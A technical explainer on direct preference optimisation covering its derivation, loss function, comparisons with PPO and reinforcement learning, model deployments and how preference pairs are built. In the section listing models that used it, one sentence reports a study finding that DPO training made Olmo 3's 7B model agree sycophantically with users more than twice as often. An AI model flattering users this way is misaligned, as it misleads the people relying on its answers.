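# Direct preference optimisation in deployed chat, summarisation and code systems

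## What direct preference optimisation does to a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on prompts that each come with two answers, one better and one worse. It raises the model's probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a more direct way to reach a goal that developers were already pursuing with reinforcement learning, and reported results at least as good on models of up to six billion parameters. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, DPO caught on some months later, once people had found suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. He writes that DPO or one of its variants was used to train Zephyr-β in October 2023 and later Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and other openly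 released models.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting pretrained model can assign a probability to any continuation of any text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. DPO works with these sums.

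Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. A pretrained model may well continue a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this mismatch. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. At OpenAI, contractors wrote the answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

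SFT gives the model one good answer per prompt, which somebody must be able to write, and no information about what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues point out that judging answers is often easier than writing them. They also describe a problem with imitating all of the training data. A coding assistant should learn common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but when it writes code it should favour the high-quality code that may have been rare in that data. A comparison between two programs directly indicates which one the model should favour.

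Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a popular open-source training library, gives a minimal example: the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". People can mark the answers themselves or use an LLM judge, which is a language model that compares or grades answers in a person's place. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that LLM judges tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first.

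The stages usually run in this order, with more after them. Lambert's *Training Overview* summarises Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, in three stages: SFT on roughly a million examples, then preference training on roughly a million pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts. In RLVR, a program such as an answer checker supplies the score.

### The classic method, with a reward model

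Before DPO, learning from pairs generally meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard example is the InstructGPT models of Ouyang and colleagues, whose training had three steps after SFT.

The team first collected comparisons by having labellers rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave six to 36 pairs per prompt. The labels were noisy, with two labellers agreeing on about 73% of comparisons.

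Then came the reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The team built it from the SFT model by removing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and training the network to give higher scores to the answers that labellers preferred. The loss for this rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

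P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, and the derivation of DPO relies on this property.

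The last step was the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This needs prompts but no further human labels, and InstructGPT used 31,000 of them. There is a danger in it, because a reward model is accurate only for text resembling the text on which it learned. A language model that chases the score far enough can end up producing answers that score well and read badly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the SFT model:

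maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the model in training (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer) over answers that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The positive number β (beta) sets how strongly the formula penalises that divergence.

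The procedure worked well enough that labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But a PPO run of this kind uses four networks at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value function that estimates how much reward to expect. It also has to generate new answers throughout training.

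### Four steps to remove the reward model

The penalised objective has an exact analytical solution. Rafailov and colleagues use four steps of algebra to turn that solution into an expression for the reward in terms of the language model.

Step one is to solve the objective. Fix a prompt x. Of all the ways to spread probability over the possible answers y, the best one is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

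The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as the reference policy "tilted" by reward. Dividing by the normalising term Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rearranged into −β times the divergence between π and π_opt, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π_opt.

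The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from its starting point. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the formula multiplies the starting model's odds of choosing it over the other by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

This solution cannot be applied directly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

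Step two turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

If a policy is optimal for some reward, the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's determines that reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This explains the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

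Step three puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, once for the chosen answer and once for the rejected one.

In step four the troublesome term disappears. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between them. What is left is

P(chosen preferred) = σ(β log[π_opt(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π_opt(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

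Every quantity here is a probability that a language model can compute for a given text.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by restricting rewards to the form β log(π/π_ref). Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one of the DPO form, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

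### The loss, with a worked example

For training, the model being trained takes the place of π_opt, and the optimiser adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(β[(log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected))])

and the training loss is the average over all pairs. The terms π(chosen) and π(rejected) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two answers, each conditional on the prompt, and π_ref(chosen) and π_ref(rejected) are the reference model's probabilities for the same texts. The logarithms are natural ones. The difference log π − log π_ref is an answer's log-ratio, and β times the log-ratio is its implicit reward. The whole expression inside σ, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, is the margin.

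Take β = 0.1 and a pair with these made-up log-probabilities:

| Answer | Reference model | Model in training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 |

The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model (e² ≈ 7.4), and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. At the start of training the model was identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios were 0, the modelled probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

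A larger β tends to keep the model closer to the reference model, because a much smaller departure is enough to satisfy the loss. For the modelled probability to reach 0.9, the log-ratios must differ by 22 when β is 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β is 0.5.

### Which pairs pull hardest

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which the optimiser moves the model's parameters, has a simple structure. For each pair the update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, lowers that of the rejected answer, and scales both by

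β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

The σ factor is the pair's weight. In the worked example it is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. A pair with a margin of +3 has a weight of 0.05 and barely changes the model. A pair with a margin of −3 has its implicit rewards in the wrong order and gets a weight of 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model produce degenerate text.

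A pair's weight depends on the model's own margin, not on how much better the chosen answer is. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the calculation for the start of training, when every margin is zero and every pair therefore has a weight of exactly 1/2. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that when pairs are selected by a rubric score, a pair whose answers are five points apart starts with the same weight as a pair whose answers are one point apart. A plain DPO label records which answer won but not by how much, so a team that cares about the size of the gap has to account for it when selecting the data.

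### A relative measure

The loss measures how much each answer's probability has changed from its value before DPO training, then compares the two changes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) emphasises that the loss does not fix the absolute probability of either answer, so both can fall while the margin grows. This effect is known as likelihood displacement.

Training also doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities in the table were −40 for the chosen answer and −30 for the rejected one, and training moved them to −38 and −33. The log-ratios would still be +2 and −3, and the loss would still be 0.47, but the rejected answer would be about 150 times as likely as the chosen one.

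Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a critique on cases like this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Their condition compares the reference model's log-probability lead for the rejected answer with the true difference in reward divided by β. When the lead is larger, they argue, DPO and RLHF no longer optimise the same objective, and DPO can settle on a model that still gives a higher probability to the rejected answer. If the true reward difference in the altered example is 0.5, the limit is 0.5/0.1 = 5, well below the reference model's lead of 10.

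The example is a fair warning, but the claim that the two methods diverge is harder to accept. The optimal RLHF policy from step one also leaves the rejected answer ahead by the same 5 units of log-probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as the correct trade-off between reward and penalty. The four steps of the derivation never assume that the chosen answer ends up more likely. The problem lies in the objective that both methods share, which penalises moving away from the reference model. This penalty preserves the model's faults as well as its strengths, so a team whose SFT model strongly favours poor answers should probably fix that model first.

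### What a team needs to run it

Direct preference optimisation starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for a dialogue dataset, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the chosen answers, so that the texts in the pairs would not be too unlike what the reference model produces.

The frozen copy requires no extra training, and Hugging Face's trainer uses the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another. The main drawback is the memory needed to hold two models. Because the reference model never changes, a team can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once, store them and unload the model. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory.

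In the original outline, the SFT model writes both answers in each pair and people choose between them, though according to the paper, teams would rather reuse public datasets. The loss takes only a few lines of code, which subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from the trained model's, take the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, multiply it by β and apply the log-sigmoid function.

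DPO training only requires the model to compute probabilities for existing answers, not generate new ones, so a training step is much like an SFT step with two texts instead of one. There is also no reward model or value function to train or hold in memory. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert attributes a drawback of this approach to the fixed dataset. PPO scores what the model currently writes, including any faults that have developed during training. Plain DPO uses only answers collected before the run, so the coverage of those answers limits how good the result can be.

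## Why teams choose it, and what they use instead

Teams have mostly chosen DPO because it takes less hardware and engineering than reinforcement learning, and the first tests suggested that its results were no worse. In later comparisons, well-tuned reinforcement learning mostly did better, by a small margin on chat and a large one on competitive programming. Teams have since switched to reinforcement learning for tasks whose answers a program can check. Several 2026 training recipes still include DPO, usually as one stage among others.

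### The reasons teams give

The most obvious reason to choose DPO is that it needs fewer resources than PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) rate it as more efficient in computing, speed and engineering effort. They note that generating new answers during training, which DPO avoids, is usually slow. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper with advice for practitioners, lists a budget of four to eight times the training cost among the conditions for choosing PPO.

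DPO also leaves less to tune because it has fewer parts. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a report on a language model specialised in statistics, describes a team that began with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. The results were disappointing, so the team switched to DPO, which does not need an explicit reward model or complex reinforcement learning updates. One of the DPO models did best across three benchmarks and became the main candidate for the last stage of fine-tuning.

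Rafailov and colleagues put more weight on stability, and they trace PPO's instability to the normalising term Z(x) in their derivation. That term acts as a baseline, a measure of how well answers to a given prompt usually score. Without a good estimate of it, reinforcement learning updates vary widely from one sample to the next. PPO trains a value function to estimate it, which can be hard to do. In DPO the term cancels, so DPO doesn't need to estimate it.

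The claim is only partly true. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, reports that DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and that changing one optimiser setting made this rarer. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Ordinary DPO converged but left this model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The team suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, because it had been set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. Turning the mechanism off reduced the share of tokens whose first-choice expert differed from the SFT model's from 54% to 5%, and DPO then improved the answers without harming the model's reasoning.

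DPO also appeals to teams because it can learn from stored comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the method doesn't depend on how the answers were produced, so they can come from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, reports gains from pairing a strong model's answers with a much weaker model's, even after imitating the strong answers had stopped helping.

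Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a DPO run is quick to repeat, so a team can try many versions of its data. He thinks the data often matters far more than the algorithm.

### Who has used it

Lambert names the first five models in the table below, and the developers' own reports document the others. Among those reports, *Ministral 3* (2026) covers small open models that the French company Mistral trained with online DPO, in which the model generates both answers during training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one pass of DPO over stored pairs, with each answer's implicit reward averaged over its length.

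| Model | Year | Purpose | Place of DPO | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β | 2023 | Chat | After SFT | Released model, offline scores |
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | Chat | After SFT | Released model, offline scores |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2024 | General assistant | After SFT | Released model, offline scores |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | General assistant | After SFT | Released model, offline scores |
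| Tülu 3 | 2024 | General assistant | Between SFT and RLVR | Released model, offline scores |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Reasoning | Between SFT and RLVR | Released model, offline scores |
| Ministral 3 | 2026 | Chat and reasoning | Last, after SFT or after GRPO | Released model, offline scores |
| StatLLaMA | 2026 | Statistics | After SFT, before a final fine-tuning | Research experiment |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | Reasoning | Between SFT and reinforcement learning | Released model, offline scores |
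| Limite 1B | 2026 | Compact model | After distillation, before reinforcement learning | Technical report |

Nothing in the table is based on measurements from a live product. In 2023, DPO was typically the last stage of training, but from Tülu 3 onwards it has more often prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Later stages don't necessarily undo its side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter model agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO as before, and that the rate stayed high through RLVR.

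### DPO against PPO

Most of the direct evidence on DPO and PPO dates from 2023 and 2024. The language models tested had at most 34 billion parameters and are now old, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores.

Rafailov and colleagues tested summarisation on Reddit posts. They tuned the same SFT version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with DPO and with PPO, then used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. With each method at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. PPO's results got much worse at high temperatures, while DPO's held up better. On news articles, which were not in the preference data, DPO won 36% of its comparisons and PPO 26%.

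DPO's four-point lead on the Reddit posts is smaller than the effect of changing the judge's prompt. When GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, it chose DPO's 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also mentioned conciseness. People chose DPO's 58% of the time, which is better evidence for the method than GPT-4's choices.

Their dialogue test lacked a strong PPO model for comparison. They trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, but the public PPO model they found did no better than an untuned model. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well as this computationally demanding procedure or better. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO directly on the same data,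 using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

The differences were much larger in programming. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of competition problems that come with test cases. In PPO, the model received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and nothing otherwise. For APPS, the team ran DPO iteratively, using preference pairs made from the model's own programs. For CodeContests, it also ran plain DPO on the correct and incorrect programs in the dataset.

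| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Plain DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The APPS columns give the share of problems the model solved with five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the team checked them against the public tests and submitted ten. After one pass through the data, the plain DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

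Ivison and colleagues kept more conditions equal. They started every run from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, gave both methods the same preference pairs from five public datasets, and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in programming, where it won on every dataset. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset of votes from the website Chatbot Arena, on which DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

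All of these gaps look small compared with the effect of the preference data. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

### Why the results differ

Part of the reason is that PPO is easy to run badly. With a batch of 64 examples and no special tuning, Xu and colleagues' PPO run solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the score of the SFT model it started from. They raised this to 44.4% by normalising the reward signal, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained one. A researcher who compared DPO with the untuned version would have drawn the opposite conclusion about PPO. The public PPO model in the original dialogue test may well have had similar problems.

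DPO does worse when the answers in its training data differ from what the model itself writes. Xu and colleagues measured this on a dataset of safety comparisons. When they started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, 55.4% of DPO's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% of PPO's. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. They then had the model write new answers, labelled those with a reward model and repeated the process. By the second round, 99.7% of DPO's answers were safe, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's.

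The paper also explains the problem theoretically. If there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contains a single pair in which A beats B, the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B. Training can therefore minimise the loss by pushing B to zero, while leaving A at 0.1 and giving the remaining 0.9 to C, which never appears in the data. In a toy simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

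Xu and colleagues' proof that DPO can reach bad solutions that PPO cannot holds only if the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, which real language models don't do. If C has even a small probability, a reward model that overrates it can lead PPO to the same bad solution. In practice, PPO differs from plain DPO in that it scores C once the model starts to write it, while plain DPO never does.

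### Fresh answers close most of the gap

If stale answers are the main problem, DPO with fresh answers should match reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept the DPO loss and varied how often the model that writes the answers received the latest weights: never (offline), every few steps (semi-online) or at every step (online). For mathematics, a checker marked answers right or wrong, and each pair contained one of each. For chat, a reward model scored several answers, and the best and worst formed the pair. They compared the results with those of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

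| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The Math500 column shows the percentage of correct answers, and the other two columns are chat benchmarks scored by an LLM judge. On Math500, the last three rows differ by about as much as the measurement error. Online DPO leads on one chat benchmark and GRPO on the other. Offline DPO trails in every column, so for this model most of the deficit came from training on older answers and little from the loss function.

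The programming results of Xu and colleagues fit this less well, since iterative DPO did worse than SFT there even with test cases to label the programs. A difference in how the two studies built their training pairs may explain this. When Code Llama failed to write any correct program, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts that didn't produce both right and wrong answers, so both answers in every pair were the model's own. No one has yet tested this explanation directly.

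Online DPO loses much of what made DPO attractive, because it needs a reward model or a checker and has to generate answers throughout the run. The Meta study used 32 GPUs for training and at least eight more to generate answers. Online DPO still saves some computation because each training step uses two answers per prompt, while GRPO uses a whole group. The semi-online version can also generate answers while training continues. In mathematics, updating the model that generates the answers every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, but on chat, training was unstable at that interval.

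Mistral accepted this trade-off for Ministral 3. At each step the model writes two answers, and a separate model predicts which one people would prefer. The loss uses the predicted probability in place of a hard label, so a near tie has little effect. *Ministral 3* reports significantly better agreement with human preferences than with SFT or offline DPO. It also reports that models sometimes write in endless loops, a fault that stored answers would not have revealed. The team automatically marked any looping answer as the loser.

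### Checkable tasks and specialist teachers

When a unit test or answer checker can score every attempt, a team doesn't need to collect opinions about which of two answers is better. PPO's training on APPS already worked this way, though it wasn't called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In his November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) dates the larger change to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which put large-scale reinforcement learning at the centre of the training recipe. He cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that training after pretraining will take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

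DPO is still useful for these tasks as a step before RLVR. *Olmo 3* compares 1,000 steps of RLVR starting from the SFT model with 1,000 steps starting from the DPO model. The DPO model was consistently the better starting point, and SFT followed by DPO and then RLVR gave the best results overall.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train a separate specialist model, or teacher, for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then transfer their skills into a single student model. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that field computes how probable it finds each token. As *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains, the training signal is zero where student and teacher agree and grows the more they differ. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2,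 training makes the student more likely to write it. Distillation therefore provides a correction for every token, while DPO provides only one judgement for each pair of complete answers.

Other developers soon adopted the approach. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. The twelve would not all fit in GPU memory, so the team kept one there and swapped in the others as prompts required. That is far beyond the budget of most teams that choose DPO for its low cost. Nvidia itself used the approach for its Nemotron 3.5 Super model but not for the companion model, Lightning. The approach may also be more elaborate than necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation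 on fixed data does equally well, and that merging the specialists' weights recovers most of the gain.

DPO can be one stage of these recipes. The Instella team trained its model with DPO on 150,000 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train an expert model for following instructions. In the last stage, both models served as teachers, so that the student would gain the expert's skill and keep the DPO model's ability in mathematics and reasoning.

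### The work that still suits DPO

DPO remains most useful where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't write a test for it. Chat is the clearest example. The Ministral team found that its reasoning models were weaker in ordinary conversation, a common complaint about such models, so it applied online DPO after GRPO. Chat benchmark scores rose significantly for the 8B and 14B models. The 3B model gained little on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so the company released the DPO version.

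Tests by Ivison and colleagues also show that DPO can change how a model answers much more readily than what it knows. Their best DPO models gained more than eight points over SFT in both instruction following and truthfulness, but factual knowledge scores moved by about a point at most with any of the 14 datasets.

Training only on chat can make a model worse at mathematics. In Lanchantin and colleagues' study, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3 and kept the gains in chat.

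### DPO as a hosted service

A company without its own training hardware could buy DPO from OpenAI. In its guide, OpenAI recommends the method for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone and style. The customer uploads a file of text-only preference pairs, each comparing a single turn of a conversation. Customers can set β between 0 and 2 or let OpenAI choose it. OpenAI advises them to run SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks its deployment if the model fails too many examples in any category.

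OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, including DPO. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Fine-tuned models work only until OpenAI retires their base models. The DPO guide lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains one of them on the last possible day will have about a week to use it. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns doesn't include GPT-4.1 nano. Teams can still use their preference pairs after the service ends, because converting them for an open-source trainer and an open model takes little work.

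### Choosing a method

- If a program can check the answers, use RLVR. A round of DPO beforehand is worth testing when suitable pairs already exist.
- If quality is a matter of judgement, start with offline DPO on stored pairs. It is the cheapest experiment, and better data will probably help more than a different algorithm.
- If offline DPO stalls, or the model develops faults that the stored answers don't contain, have the current model write new pairs. This requires a reward model or an LLM judge that the team trusts.
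- Consider distillation from several teachers only when strong specialists already exist and the difficulty is combining them.

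## Building the preference pairs

DPO learns only from the differences between the answers in each pair, and in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, changing the dataset shifted average scores by almost ten points. Much of the work therefore comes before training. A team chooses prompts, collects several answers to each, labels the answers and pairs them. It then filters the pairs and removes anything that overlaps with its test sets. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports experiments on most of these steps. Its answers and labels came from models available in 2024, so its results are a baseline for judging later recipes.

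### Choosing the prompts

The Tülu team trained its 8-billion-parameter model on about 271,000 pairs and its 70-billion-parameter model on about 334,000. Many of the prompts came from the SFT data. Others came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt.

Benchmark scores rose as the team added pairs with new prompts, but adding more pairs for the same prompts didn't help. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can form six pairs, so the team could build 383,000 pairs from its 64,000 prompts without generating new answers. On average the larger set did no better than 64,000 pairs, and it did slightly worse on three benchmarks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a tiny test on writing sonnets, where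 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no improvement over SFT and 65 pairs from 65 prompts brought a very small one.

The team compared 100,000 prompts used in SFT with 100,000 unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts worked slightly better, and the best mix contained both kinds.

*Olmo 3* reports that scores for chat and logic puzzles rose until the dataset reached 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which adding more either had no effect or lowered them. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising, so the team tuned the dataset's size. Careful selection can also make up for size. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a curated mix of 190,000 examples beat the Tülu pairs on one group of benchmarks by 2.1 points with a Llama model and 2.8 points with a Qwen model.

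Choosing subjects for the prompts is difficult because adding prompts on a subject may not improve the model's skill in it. The Tülu team added synthetic mathematics and programming prompts, and neither set improved the skill it was meant for. The Olmo team found that extra programming prompts lowered programming scores. A prompt's subject doesn't determine how the two answers differ. For example, two programs may both be correct and differ only in how much explanation comes with them, so the pair teaches the model something about explanations. The Olmo team built nine mixes by hand, guided by tests of each subject, and its final choice beat near-uniform random sampling.

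### Collecting the answers

For each prompt, the Tülu team drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones and had each write an answer. These answers are off-policy data because they come from models other than the one being trained. For some prompts, the team added on-policy data by having its own SFT model write one of the two answers in a pair. Even in the set the team called strictly on-policy, every pair included an answer from an outside model.

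Including the SFT model's own answers gave a higher average score than using only off-policy answers to the same prompts. In the final mix, about 19,000 of the 116,000 pairs built on SFT prompts contained an on-policy answer.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why the source of the answers matters. A training step makes an answer in the data more likely if it beats the answers it is paired with more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it beats them less often than predicted. At the start of training the predicted rate is one half, so an answer has to win more than half of its comparisons to become more likely. If a model has a bad habit that none of the outside models share, off-policy pairs may never correct it.

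The theorem treats each answer as separate, but real answers are related. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair, it also became more likely to produce another answer similar in meaning to the chosen one. This spillover helps explain why teams can get good results by training on answers their own model would never have written word for word.

### Labelling the answers

Human rating is slow. If a person needed one minute to read and rate an answer, rating four answers to each of Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts would take about 18,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. Human labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

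The Tülu team used GPT-4o as a judge to rate every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, then averaged the four ratings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $10,000, or roughly four cents per pair. A cheaper judge might have done almost as well. When the Tülu team had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and ran DPO on each set of labels, the trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o.

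Judges make systematic errors, including a well-known preference for longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs in Olmo 3's judged data before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) adds two other biases, towards formatting and towards answers that resemble the judge's own writing. It is also unclear how closely judges agree with people. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, while Zheng and colleagues found 80% agreement on other data.

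The easiest way to label preference pairs is by model size. A large model and a small one each answer the prompt, and the large model's answer is marked as chosen, so no judge is needed. On pairs from two small Qwen models, this rule agreed with GPT-4o 80.5% of the time. Some of the remaining pairs are mislabelled, but a worse problem is that the two models differ in many habits besides quality, and training on these labels rewards all of the large model's habits.

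Products and tools can supply labels as well, for example through support agents' edits, unit tests for code, or users' clicks and ratings.

### Turning scores into pairs

Suppose a judge scores four answers to one prompt 9, 7, 6 and 3. The DPO loss uses only which answer won each pair, so the choice of pairs determines what the model can learn from the scores.

| Method | Pairs | Average gap | Effect of the first training step |
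|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 9 over 3 | 6 | Raises the 9, lowers the 3 |
| Best with a random other | 9 over 7, 6 or 3 | 3.7 | Raises the 9, lowers one of the others |
| Adjacent scores | 9 over 7, 7 over 6, 6 over 3 | 2 | Raises the 9, lowers the 3 |

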